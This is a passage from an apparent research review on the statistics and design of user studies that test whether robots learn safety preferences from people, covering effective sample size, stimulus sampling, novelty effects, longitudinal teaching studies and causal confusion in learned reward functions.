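Safety can limit the number of trials on a real robot arm. Vanc and colleagues replayed most demonstrations at least three times, but they ran the roughly 4 percent that could have damaged the robot or the equipment only once and counted each as a failure. This was a reasonable way to avoid damage without dropping these cases from the results, but researchers may end up with the least data on the most dangerous behaviour.

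### Why 144 episodes are not 144 observations

Suppose twelve people each spend twelve episodes with a robot, as in the SECURE user study. That makes 144 episodes, but one person's episodes have a lot in common. She may be a lenient judge, she may stand unusually close to the arm, or she may have taught it badly. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of all the variation that comes from differences between people. The design effect then shows how much information the repetition costs:

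design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of episodes per person. With twelve episodes each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3. Dividing 144 by 4.3 gives an effective sample of about 33 independent episodes.

| People | Episodes per person | Total episodes | Effective sample, if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 144 | 33 |
| 12 | 24 | 288 | 36 |
| 24 | 6 | 144 | 58 |
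| 48 | 3 | 144 | 90 |

Doubling the number of people while halving the episodes per person increases the effective sample size much more than doubling the episodes per person, which adds almost nothing. With twelve people, the effective sample size can't exceed 12/0.3, or 40, however many episodes each person completes.

Correlation between episodes from the same person also weakens the limits a study can place on rare violations. If all 144 episodes are independent and free of violations, they rule out violation rates above about 2 percent. With an effective sample of 33, the limit rises to about 9 percent. Vanc and colleagues collected more than 600 rollouts, but these came from 168 demonstrations by eight people. With the same correlation of 0.3, the rollouts would be equivalent to about 26 independent ones for estimating an average across everyone.

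The formula applies to averages such as the share of episodes that people rate as safe. It overstates the uncertainty in many paired comparisons. A lenient judge scores both robots generously, so her leniency cancels out when researchers subtract one score from the other. But some people may benefit from a lesson more than others, and researchers still have to allow for that.

A multilevel model can handle both kinds of variation by estimating differences between people along with the effect of the lesson. *A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction* (Hoffman and Zhao, 2020) generally recommends such models for repeated measurements. Using one can keep researchers from treating 144 related episodes as independent evidence, but it can't make up for having too few people in the study.

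### Objects are a sample too

Suppose the coffee robot has learned to keep clear of a laptop, and the researchers test it with a tablet, a phone, a camera, a radio and a calculator. It keeps clear of each one 20 times. These 100 successful trials are fairly good evidence about those five devices, but they amount to only five observations about electronics in general.

The calculation for clean rollouts also applies to objects. If the researchers had drawn the five devices at random from all the electronics in people's homes, the robot could succeed with all five and still mishandle up to 45 percent of the rest. To lower that limit to 10 percent, they would need to test 29 devices without a failure. Repeating the test with the same five wouldn't lower the limit. Lookalikes such as the book need their own sample.

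Psychologists have the same difficulty with the words, faces and pictures they show to participants. Wells and Windschitl (1999) use the term "stimulus sampling" for including several examples of a category, and argue that researchers need it whenever the examples might differ. Wolsiefer explains that when an analysis ignores those differences, the results generalize to new participants only if researchers show them exactly the same stimuli. In brain imaging, *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five highly variable people with five others, yet many are content with equally small sets of stimuli.

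The statistical remedy is to treat both people and stimuli as random samples from larger populations. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue for this in language research, where no experiment can include every possible word and sentence. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, extended the approach to social psychology, where they found that researchers seldom accounted for the sampling of stimuli.

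Applied to the coffee robot, a simple version starts with D, the difference between the scores that one person gives the taught and untaught robots with one object:

D = δ + a + b + e

Here δ is the average benefit of the lesson, a is how far this person's benefit departs from the average, b is how far this object's does, and e is whatever remains. If n people each judge both robots with all k objects, the standard error, or typical error in the estimate of δ, is

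SE = √(σₐ²/n + σ_b²/k + σₑ²/(nk))

where each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding term. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions only about the tested objects can leave out the middle term. The following table assumes that each standard deviation is 1 rating point.

| People | Objects | Standard error for these objects | Standard error for objects of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
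| 100 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Suppose that in a study with 12 people and 5 electronic devices, the lesson raises ratings by 1 point on average. For those five devices, the increase is more than three standard errors above zero, which is strong evidence of an effect. For electronics in general, it is less than two standard errors above zero, which is not statistically significant. Adding 15 devices would strengthen the evidence for electronics in general more than recruiting 88 more people would.

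The tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* says the real advantage of linear mixed effects models over simpler tests is that their results can generalize to new stimuli as well as new participants. But the models assume that the tested objects are a random sample of the objects the claim is about, and robotics researchers often pick objects by hand. If they choose five devices that are easy to detect on camera, the analysis will generalize from those devices as if they were typical. Researchers also need to test enough objects to estimate how much objects differ, and five give only a rough estimate.

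The order of the objects matters too. According to the paper on brain imaging, showing everyone the stimuli in the same order mixes the effects of the stimuli with those of the order. If every teacher sees the robot pass the phone first and the tablet last, researchers can't tell whether the tablet was easier or the teachers had relaxed.

Few studies have large samples of both people and objects. In SECURE's coffee study and the Delft experiments, people worked with only one cup or one obstacle. TidyBot's benchmark had 96 scenarios and ManiGuard had 1,000, but no participants judged the robot in these tests. A study could test more objects with the same effort by giving each participant a different selection from a long list. For example, twelve people with five objects each could cover 60 objects.

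### Do findings in human-robot interaction replicate?

Small samples are a problem across the field. In *Crisis Ahead?*, Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022) looked for signs of trouble in nine meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Four of the meta-analyses reported the typical number of participants.

| Subject of the meta-analysis | Studies pooled | Median participants |
|---|---|---|
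| Personal space around robots | 27 | 37 |
| Children's trust in robots | 20 | 29 |
| Design of robots for work | 81 | 22 |
| Unease about humanlike robots | 49 | 21 |

In another review, on cognitive training with robots, about three quarters of the studies had fewer than 20 participants. Most of the effects in these reviews were small to moderate, and Leichtmann and colleagues conclude that many studies were probably too small to detect them reliably. The reviewers also criticized missing statistics, vague concepts and unvalidated questionnaires.

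Running more statistical tests makes at least one false positive more likely. Leichtmann and colleagues give the example of five tests, each with a 5 percent risk of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. A study that compares two teaching methods on five rating scales can easily run that risk. Researchers can avoid this increase by naming one main measure in advance or by setting a stricter threshold for each test.

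Few researchers had tried to repeat earlier studies when Leichtmann and colleagues wrote their review. Ullman and colleagues made the most thorough attempt, because they doubted one of their own results, which came from only 42 people. They repeated the study with the same robot and 200 people, with a different robot and 140 people, and online with 396 people. Most of the original results did not appear in any of the three repeat studies, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that their main finding had been a false positive.

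Other replication attempts were harder to interpret. One team tested whether 107 people would give a humanoid robot flattering answers, as people had done with a computer in an earlier study, and found no significant effect. Another repeated a robot study in virtual reality with 38 people and got different results, which either the small sample or the change from a physical robot could explain. Three laboratories in Germany, the United States and Mexico tested groups of 47, 51 and 72 people. They confirmed an effect on how people respond when they share a task with a partner, but two lost the data needed to test a second hypothesis about how people saw the robot.

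Riek, Gunes and colleagues describe further replications from a 2020 conference that had invited such studies. One, in Europe, confirmed earlier findings about how people react to a car that seems driverless but has a hidden driver, although online participants were less likely to believe that the car was driving itself. Another found that a robot's ability to follow people's attention made it seem more socially present to adults watching online, but not to children who met the robot. Missing software is one reason replications are rare. Of 800 papers at a large robotics conference in 2017, only 16 referred to source code that someone could get to run, and 15 of those required extensive extra work.

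In *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications*, Campos and Adorno (2024) tested whether people work better with a robot that uses signals such as gaze and facial expressions as well as speech, as several earlier papers had suggested. In experiments with a virtual agent and a humanoid robot, people found the agent more acceptable, sociable and transparent when it used these signals. But they didn't finish the task significantly faster, and their errors changed only when the task was difficult. This is another reason for studies of taught safety not to treat better ratings as evidence of better behaviour.

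None of these replications involved teaching a robot a safety preference. Many measured first impressions, which vary a great deal and may barely change when the robot is altered slightly. A safety barrier can have a much larger effect. SECURE's knife test recorded ten dangerous episodes in one condition and none in the other, a difference so extreme that chance would produce one like it less than once in 90,000 comparisons. The failed replications are more directly relevant to claims that people trust one teaching method more than another, prefer it or feel safer with it.

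### The argument over large samples

Hoffman and Zhao's primer, written for researchers without training in experiments, begins with a roboticist who shows five students a video of a robot walking beside a person. Four say they would trust the robot to be safe, and the roboticist concludes that it is doing well. But with only five answers, the share of all students who would agree could be anywhere from 28 to 99 percent. The students may also have wanted to please, and watching a video is different from walking beside the robot.

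They advise researchers to state the hypothesis and a fair baseline first, then choose the number of participants based on the size of the effect the study needs to detect. A study comparing two separate groups needs 64 people per group to detect a medium effect. With 15 per group, their example of the field's traditionally small samples, it has only a 26 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. They also want researchers to publish their plans beforehand, assign people to conditions at random, and report every test with its effect size. They warn against checking the results and then recruiting more people until a difference becomes significant.

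Trafton, Raymond and Khemlani (2021), in *The Power of Theory*, called the primer "an excellent paper overall". Fischer (2020), in *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, agreed that it would help students but objected to making it the standard for the whole field. Fischer argues that if reviewers insist on 64 people per condition, researchers will have to stay in the laboratory. Many workplaces don't have 64 employees, a school class has 20 to 30 children, and a care home has a limited number of residents. In a shopping centre, conditions vary so much that researchers might have to record and analyse hundreds of encounters.

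Fischer notes that volunteers in laboratory studies tend to be interested in new technology, know the experiment is safe and have nothing else to do during it. Researchers may learn little from a hundred such people about someone who is cooking dinner while a robot carries a knife past her. Fischer also doubts that replication should be the field's first priority, because many results depend so heavily on the people, the task and the surroundings that researchers shouldn't expect them to hold elsewhere.

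This last argument supports field studies better than it supports claims about generalization. If a result holds only in the original setting, researchers can't say that the lesson carries over to other settings. Fischer is right that more volunteers from the same campus won't solve this, but a small field study won't show how common a problem is. The two kinds of study can complement each other. For example, observing a few households may reveal that people leave phones under newspapers, and researchers can then run hundreds of rollouts with partly hidden phones.

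The practical conflict is also smaller than it seems, because the figure of 64 applies to separate groups, and a paired comparison needs only about 34 people to detect a medium effect. Several laboratories can share the recruiting, as the three in the replication study did. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that the power of every such study be reported, but that reviewers not reject studies for falling below a fixed level. Riek and colleagues likewise criticize reviewers who demand a particular number of participants whatever the contribution. They add that researchers often feel pressed to attach a user study to technical work that doesn't need one. Adding a study of eight people for this reason can make a paper look better supported without providing much more evidence.

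### When a small study is enough

A small study can show that a method works for people other than its inventors. Xie and colleagues showed this with fifteen people, who corrected a simulated drone and arm. Estimating what share of the public could use the method would require a larger and more varied group.

Small groups are also good at finding common problems. If an instruction confuses one person in five, there is a 93 percent chance that it will confuse at least one of twelve participants. If it confuses one person in twenty, the chance is only 46 percent. Testing with a few people before the main study is therefore worthwhile, although Bartlett and colleagues caution that such pilot studies give unreliable estimates of effect sizes. Researchers who base the main study's sample size on an overestimated effect will recruit too few people.

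Researchers studying a robot for people with a rare disability may be able to reach only a handful of potential users. Bartlett and colleagues accept underpowered studies in such cases if the researchers explain the limitation and avoid strong conclusions. They also see an ethical problem, since these studies may take up vulnerable people's time without being able to answer the question. One option is to ask a narrower question. A study with five users can test many objects with each person to examine whether the robot learned what that person wanted, and leave open how well it would work for others.

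A single failure can also be informative. If the coffee robot recognizes the tablet and still carries a cup over it, the teacher knows after one rollout that the robot doesn't reliably follow her rule.

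## Novelty, practice and the passage of time

Suppose the coffee teacher meets her robot at two o'clock, gives it three lessons with the laptop, and watches it carry a cup past a tablet just before three. By then she is used to the robot and has had an hour's practice at teaching. She may also accept the cup passing closer than she would have at two. Any of these changes can affect the test result, whether or not the lesson carried over to the tablet.

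A novelty effect is a change in ratings or behaviour that occurs because the robot is new to the participant, and it fades with exposure. Novelty, practice and changes in what the teacher wants can each bias a result in either direction.

| What changes | How it can make transfer look better | How it can make transfer look worse |
|---|---|---|
| The robot becomes familiar | The teacher is less nervous by the final test | She is less excited by the final test |
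| She gets better at teaching | She needs fewer corrections with the tablet than she did with the laptop | Her clumsy first lessons gave the robot a poor rule |
| Her preference shifts | She approves of a pass that breaks the limit she taught | She marks the robot down for keeping to that limit |

### Which robot people see first

*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) compared people's feedback to a cute robot and an ordinary one. On average, participants rated the first robot they saw 3.86 overall and the second 3.35. In a before-and-after test of a safety lesson, participants always see the untaught robot first. With an order effect of this size, the taught robot would have to be half a point better to receive the same rating.

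Researchers usually correct for order effects by having half the participants see the taught robot first. If the lesson adds δ points to a robot's rating and being seen first adds β, one half will report a difference of δ + β and the other δ − β, which average to δ. Because the robot must be taught before anyone can see the taught version, researchers have to save an untaught copy and show both versions after the lesson.

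Balancing the order of the robots works less well when seeing one robot changes how people judge the other. In the UWU study, the cute robot scored 3.71 for cuteness when it came first and 4.29 when it came second, while the ordinary robot scored 3.14 and 2.43. The gap between the robots was 0.57 points when each was seen first, but about 1.2 points when averaged over both orders. The scores seem to come from only seven people per order, so the exact size of these gaps means little. But a teacher who has just watched an untaught arm carry coffee over her tablet might well rate the next robot generously. An unrelated task between the two robots may weaken this contrast. Researchers can also compare only the ratings of the robot each person saw first, but they then need more participants.

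When each person teaches several robots, balancing the order also ensures that beginners use each method equally often. But balancing can't show how the methods would compare once people had learned to teach.

### Getting used to a robot

Researchers can't correct for novelty by subtracting a standard amount, because ratings don't always move the same way. In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016) placed 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months. Ratings fell at first and later rose. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), a study of remotely operated robots, people found the robots less warm as the experiment went on, but felt less discomfort. Pandey and colleagues expected repeated exposure to make people feel safer, but the safety index of participants who played casualties fell from 0.88 to 0.83 between the first and second trials.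 The bystanders' index stayed at 0.94.

*The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (Howell, Kolb and colleagues, 2023) followed 40 students who had never worked around physical robots. Each student screwed nuts onto bolts while a robot arm across the table removed blocks. They completed twelve rounds in about 20 minutes and rated their comfort from 0 to 10 after each one. Comfort usually stayed much the same from one round to the next. There could still be a trend, because a rise of 0.2 points per round would be hard to notice but would add up to 2.2 points by the twelfth.

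Comfort was lower and fluctuated more when the arm reached into the student's work area. Many tests of safety around people require this overlap, so their comfort ratings may be among the least steady.

Familiarity also affects what people do. *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025) describes a robot that prompted people to stand up and move. In the second session, fewer people stood up immediately, and they were active for less time. The novelty may have worn off, or people may have felt less need to be polite. Someone teaching a robot could similarly stop correcting it. A study that counts corrections would then record an improvement even though the robot's behaviour had not changed.

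Giving participants a few minutes with the robot before the first rating removes some of the novelty, but ratings took months to recover in the study by de Graaf and colleagues. Researchers have to invite people back to measure changes that slow.

### Following people for several weeks

According to *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026), most research on robots in public places looks at isolated encounters or pools different users, and little of it follows the same individuals. When studies do follow individuals, the evidence can be thin. In *Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?* (2026), one runner trained with a robot pacemaker for five sessions. He found it slightly less fun after the first session but became a little more willing to use it again.

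For *Feeding the Coffee Habit* (2023), Lim, Robb and colleagues ran a robot barista in a university common room for six weeks. It took spoken orders, operated a coffee machine and remembered its customers' usual drinks. Of the 53 people who signed up, 21 completed the surveys at both the start and the end. Their negative attitudes towards robots averaged 2.39 out of 5 at the start and 2.40 at the end (p = 0.904).

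Novelty may still have had an effect. The survey asked about robots in general, and Lim and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that it measures a stable trait. They did not ask about trust in the barista at the start, so they could not compare the final score with a first-day one. The robot requested extra feedback after every third drink, which could have revealed a trend, but it received only 12 responses, from eight people.

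The 32 people who didn't complete both surveys may have differed from those who did. If people who dislike a robot stop using it, its average rating rises even if nobody changes their mind. Lim and colleagues avoided that error by comparing the same 21 people at both points, but their result applies only to people who stayed. In a study of taught safety, the robot could have frightened the people who left.

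In *Creating a Robot Coach for Mindfulness and Wellbeing*, Bodala, Churamani and Gunes (2020) compared a human mindfulness coach with a humanoid robot that the same coach controlled from another room. Nine people had the human coach and nine had the robot, for five weekly sessions. Ratings of the robot's likeability, intelligence and resemblance to a living thing or a person did not change significantly, but with nine people the study could have missed a moderate drop. Ratings of the robot's movement and conversation rose, although its appearance and functions stayed the same. If the participants had been teaching the robot, researchers might have attributed that rise to the lessons. It could reflect growing familiarity, but the coach also had five weeks to get better at operating the robot.

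*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports participants' choices as well as their ratings. Six blind people walked through a museum with a suitcase-shaped guide robot once a week for three weeks, for about an hour each time. When people or objects blocked the way, participants could speak up themselves or press a button to have the robot ask for room or help.

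On average, participants let the robot do the talking 48 percent of the time in the first week and 77 percent in each of the second and third weeks. Three relied on it heavily from the start. Another went from 20 percent to 100 percent and stayed there, so a single visit would have misrepresented his long-term preference. Participants also agreed more strongly each week that the robot should be the one to ask. Hata and colleagues conclude that preferences from a single encounter may not be stable.

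One man's share went from 0 to 57 percent and back down to 13. He preferred to speak for himself, but said people often didn't hear him in the second week because the museum was so noisy. His preference may have stayed the same while the circumstances changed. A coffee teacher who allows a smaller gap on a crowded desk may likewise be applying the same rule as before.

These studies give good reason to expect that ratings and choices can change over several weeks, but they can't be used to estimate how much a safety preference would change. Their robots served drinks, led mindfulness sessions and guided people, and in none of the studies did anyone teach a robot arm what to keep away from.

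### When the preference itself changes

The most relevant study, *Living with Robots* (Koay, Syrdal and colleagues, 2007), measured how close people let a robot approach. Twelve people spent eight sessions of about an hour with a mobile robot over five weeks. In three sessions, the robot drove towards them and they pressed a button when it was as close as they wanted. The average distance was 565 millimetres in the first week, 570 in the second and 514 in the fifth.

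The change just missed statistical significance (p = 0.066), so it is only suggestive. Koay and colleagues included a measurement in the second week partly to check for novelty. This makes the result more informative, because an effect that wore off after the first encounter would have shown up by then. At first, people also let mechanical-looking robots come closer than humanlike ones, but this difference shrank over the five weeks.

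Suppose the coffee teacher taught a limit of 20 centimetres but five weeks later would accept 18. A robot that passes the tablet at 19 centimetres breaks the rule she taught, but she might still rate it as safe. The opposite change is more dangerous, because if a spill makes her want 30 centimetres, a robot that still follows the 20-centimetre rule will pass too close.

Researchers can't detect either change by balancing the order of the robots, because that compares robots within a short period. A practice session helps a little by letting first-day nerves settle before the teacher states her limit. On a return visit, researchers can ask for her limit again, but they need to ask before she sees the robot move.

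### Separating the teacher's progress from the robot's

Suppose the teacher makes eight corrections with the laptop and only three with the tablet. The robot may have applied the laptop lesson to the tablet, or the teacher may have learned what kind of push works best. To find out, researchers can have equally practised teachers start the tablet lesson with a robot that has no memory of the laptop. If they need four corrections on average, the robot's earlier lesson explains only one of the five fewer corrections. Practice, or the tablet being easier to teach, explains the other four.

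A practice session before the real lessons also helps, but it has to last until people stop improving. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Eiben and colleagues, 2025), 26 people used a joystick to show a simulated arm how to push a cube past an obstacle. They first practised until they had succeeded five times in a row or five minutes had passed. Later, while giving ten successful demonstrations at the robot's request, the median participant still failed 5 times in one group and 11 in the other.

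In one of those groups, the robot asked for demonstrations from easy starting positions first and harder ones later. In the other, it asked about positions where it was uncertain. Participants then taught without guidance, first on the same task and then on one with a second obstacle. On the new task, the resulting policies had a median success rate of 45 percent in the easy-to-hard group and 0 percent in the other.

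The first group may have become better teachers who could apply their skill to a new task, but the two groups' demonstrations also went to different learning algorithms. When both algorithms learned that task from one expert's demonstrations, the easy-to-hard method succeeded over 90 percent of the time and the other about 40 percent, so the gap between the groups reflects the algorithms as well as any difference in teaching.

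Repetition doesn't necessarily make people better teachers. In *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (Ayub, Mehta and colleagues, 2023), 40 people taught a robot the names of household objects over five sessions. With software that retained earlier lessons, the robot correctly found 53 percent of the objects people asked for in the first session and 55 percent in the last. With software that overwrote earlier lessons, the figure fell from 52 to 26 percent. The robot had more names to tell apart each session, so teaching could have improved somewhat even where scores stayed steady. But people changed how they taught very little between sessions. The main exception was that participants with programming experience showed the robot with the overwriting software more images of each object in later sessions.

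### The two-month teaching study

Sun and colleagues gathered the strongest evidence that people can learn to teach robots better and retain the skill. They first checked whether any successful demonstration is good enough to learn from. In simulation, they generated sets of 30 successful demonstrations. Policies trained on demonstrations with consistent path, grip and timing succeeded 87.5 percent of the time at grasping and 62.5 percent at inserting a peg. When any one of the three varied, success fell to between 0 and 12.5 percent.

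They therefore trained people to demonstrate consistently. They randomly divided the 20 novices into a guided and an unguided group. The novices moved real objects by hand while a headset showed a virtual robot gripper for them to line up with their fingertips. Both groups gave 90 practice demonstrations with a prism, but only the guided group saw cues for path, grip and speed.

Neither group had the cues during tests. For each test task, every participant recorded 30 new demonstrations, and the researchers trained a new policy on them. They then ran the policy ten times on a real arm. A collision, unsafe contact or lost object counted as a failure.

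| Test | Guided practice | Unguided practice |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting the prism, before practice | 14.0% | 17.0% |
| Lifting the prism, after practice | 75.0% | 15.0% |
| Lifting a cube, before practice | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Lifting a cube, after practice | 91.0% | 25.0% |
| Putting two objects in a bowl in order, after practice | 55.0% | 0.0% |
| Grasping past an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
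| Grasping five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

The cube was not part of the guided practice, so the increase from 22 to 91 percent shows that people could apply what they had learned to another object. The unguided group barely improved on the cube and did slightly worse on the prism, so repetition alone can't explain the guided group's progress. On both objects, every guided participant improved more than every unguided one, a difference clear enough to be convincing even with ten people per group.

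All 20 people came back about two months later. They had no access to the equipment in the meantime and received no refresher. For the obstacle task, they recorded 30 demonstrations passing on the left and 30 passing on the right, and the robot made 20 attempts. The fruit task used a banana, an orange, an apple, a strawberry and a pear.

The guided group still scored higher on both tasks, but the results don't measure how much anyone forgot, because nobody repeated the cube task. The unguided group scored higher on the fruit task than on the cube task, so the tasks probably differed in difficulty.

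The scores also did not depend on a robot remembering anything over the two months, because every test used a fresh policy. The study is strong evidence that a person's teaching skill can last, but it provides no evidence about whether a robot retains what it was taught.

The obstacle task is the closest to a safety test, since the researchers did not allow the arm to pass over the obstacle. The guided group's policies failed in slightly more than half of their attempts, but the success rate doesn't show how many of these failures were collisions. The researchers also chose the rule, so it was not a preference participants wanted to teach.

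An earlier study also found that people can carry teaching knowledge into new tasks. In *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability to Perform Hierarchical Abstraction* (Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), 28 people taught a robot arm by hand. After a practice task, they taught it to pack boxes, set a table, mix soil and dispense medicine, in an order that varied by group. After each kind of task, they watched a video of an expert teaching it. As the session went on, they became quicker and got better at dividing new tasks into steps that the robot could reuse.

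Because the task order varied, these gains couldn't come simply from the last tasks being easier. But everyone watched the videos, so the study can't separate the effect of the videos from that of practice. The researchers scored the demonstrations themselves, and participants never saw what the robot had learned. Sun and colleagues added an unguided comparison group, tested the resulting robots and brought people back after a delay.

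### Testing a stored lesson weeks later

To find out whether a safety lesson lasts, researchers would have to test the same person's lesson weeks later on objects she had not used to teach it. On the first day, the coffee teacher would practise on an unrelated task until she stopped improving. She would then sort a list of objects into hazardous and harmless, and say how far the cup should stay from each hazard. Next, she would teach the robot with the laptop, and the researchers would save the lesson and test it on a random selection of the other objects.

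Several weeks later, the researchers would load the saved lesson and test it on the remaining objects without further teaching. They would also repeat a few objects from the first test and run an untaught robot for comparison. Before watching either robot, the teacher would sort the list and state her distances again. The researchers could then score the taught robot against both her original and new answers.

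| Her original answers | Her current answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The robot follows them | The robot follows them | The robot still does what she taught, and she still wants it |
| The robot follows them | The robot breaks them | Her preference has changed |
| The robot breaks them | The robot follows them | Her preference has moved towards what the robot does |
| The robot breaks them | The robot breaks them | The lesson never covered these objects, or the robot or room has changed |

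The repeated objects help to interpret the last row. If the robot kept its distance from a phone on the first day and no longer does, the problem can't be that the lesson never covered phones. A saved lesson doesn't fade like a memory, but someone may have moved the camera, or later lessons may have overwritten the earlier one, as happened with Ayub and colleagues' software. If the system uses a language model to extend the lesson, an update to that model could also change how the robot treats the tablet.

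The closest existing design is *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), in which 60 people taught a robot object names over five sessions. On average, 25 days passed between the first and last sessions, and participants could ask the robot to find objects from earlier sessions. However, they taught names rather than safety preferences, chose what to test, and could reteach anything the robot got wrong. The experimenters also kept a sheet of each person's names for the objects because they did not expect people to remember them between sessions. Someone teaching safety preferences may also forget exactly what she asked for, which is another reason to record her original answers.

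Researchers who ask participants to return need to plan for dropouts. A paired comparison needs 34 participants to detect a medium effect. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the barista study, researchers would have to recruit 86 to end up with that many. But the object-naming study, which paid people for each session they attended, lost only 3 of its 63 participants.

Researchers could also let half the teachers use the robot for unrelated chores between visits and keep it away from the other half. If only the first group became comfortable with smaller distances, familiarity with the robot would be a better explanation than the passage of time.

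## Telling a learned safety rule from a surface resemblance

A robot that keeps coffee away from a tablet only because tablets are flat and rectangular will also avoid a chopping board but will carry coffee over a camera. Researchers call this mistake causal confusion, in which the system relies on a feature that merely accompanied what the person cared about.

### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

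*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem in systems that learn a reward function from comparisons. These systems use the Boltzmann-rational model described earlier, with only two movements to choose from, and training adjusts the reward function until the choices in the data are probable under it. A program made those choices using a known reward function, so the researchers could compare that function with the one the system learned. In three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

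The system learned each task from 52,326 comparisons, far more than any teacher would give. The researchers then tested it on 1,770 new comparisons. Finally, one robot practised the task with the learned reward function and another with the correct one.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
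| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward function gave the worse robot a higher score than the better one, so lack of practice doesn't explain the failures.

The feeding task shows how this can happen. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it. A correct reward could be −|d|, which is highest at the mouth, but the system learned something closer to −d. The two formulas give the same score whenever the spoon is in front of the mouth. When the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the correct formula gives −20 and the learned one gives +20, which is higher than the 0 it gives at the mouth. Nearly all the movements in the comparisons stayed in front of the face, so the data contained little evidence against the wrong formula, and the robot learned to move the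 spoon towards the back of the person's head.

Removing irrelevant measurements helped in the reaching task, where the arm had learned to spin because speed happened to correlate with high reward. It didn't help in the feeding task, where the system had misused a relevant measurement, the position of the spoon. In a separate feeding experiment, leaving out relevant measurements of the food reduced success from 97.3 to 4.0 percent. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food.

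These results matter for user studies because the faulty reward functions passed the test of judging pairs of recorded movements. A robot searches for the movement with the highest score, which may be unlike anything in the recordings. Researchers therefore need to let the taught robot choose its own movement around the tablet, in simulation first if it might do something dangerous.

### Wrong cue or ordinary failure

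When a robot fails with a new object, it may have followed the wrong cue or just moved clumsily. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these causes with a crossed test. The researchers train a policy on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swap the angles. A swapped run counts as a shortcut if the policy reaches for the bowl that went with that angle in training, and the shortcut rate is the percentage of swapped runs in which this happens. A run that fails in some other way counts as neither a success nor a shortcut.

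Policies trained on the same data had very different shortcut rates. One small policy, SmolVLA, took no shortcuts. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced its pretrained vision-language model with other models, the results generally got worse. A finding about taught safety therefore may not hold if engineers later switch to another pretrained model, even if the lessons stay the same. Gerigk and colleagues also developed a training method that makes images a less reliable guide to the task, so that the policy relies more on the instruction. The method often eliminated the shortcuts.

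Suppose the laptop on the coffee desk always stood on the left during teaching. A crossed test would put the laptop on the right and a book on the left. If the robot detours around the book and carries coffee over the laptop, it has learned to avoid the left side of the desk. If it drops the cup, we can't tell which cue it follows. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, traces failures back to the demonstrations that influenced them most, which could help engineers find the lessons that taught a wrong cue.

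Chance also affects which rule a robot learns. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes a set of simple grid games, including one where the player has to fetch a key. Most keys are yellow in training, but they can be any colour in the test. The researchers trained each method five times with different random seeds, and the number of runs that learned the wrong goal determined the method's average score. If researchers train the coffee robot only once on its three detours, they may therefore get an unusually lucky or unlucky result.

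Researchers can also examine a learned reward function without running the robot. Hwang and colleagues tested Masked IRL, which uses a language model to mark which numbers matter, by adding random noise to the irrelevant numbers and measuring how much the reward changed. It changed less than with the rival methods. A reward function that never changed would get a perfect result on this test, so researchers also need to change something relevant, such as the distance to the laptop, and check that the reward changes.

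### Adding a reason to each choice

If a comparison doesn't reveal why someone chose one movement, the person can say why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than Masked IRL, presents ReCouPLe, a method that learns from both the choice and the reason. In their example, a robot should pick up a large box for storing toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, the robot can't tell whether the person cares about size or colour.

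ReCouPLe represents a movement, a task and a reason as lists of numbers: φ, θ and ψ. The reward is φ · θ, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The method splits φ into a part that lies in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Training pushes the first part to explain the person's choice. The strict version of ReCouPLe also pushes the reward from the remainder to be equal for both movements. A looser version lets that reward differ, but encourages the reward from the first part to differ more.

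A simplified example has only two numbers, for size and redness. The task weights both equally, so θ = (1, 1), and the reason "because it is larger" is ψ = (1, 0).

| Box the robot picks up | Size, redness | Reward from size | Reward from the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | 3, 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Small blue | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Large blue | 3, 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Small red | 1, 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

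The robot correctly prefers the large red box to the small blue one. When the colours are swapped, it wrongly prefers the small red box to the large blue one, by 5 to 3. During training, the strict version penalizes the difference of 4 in the remainder. The system can remove that difference by no longer representing redness, and the robot then prefers the large blue box to the small red one, by 3 to 1.

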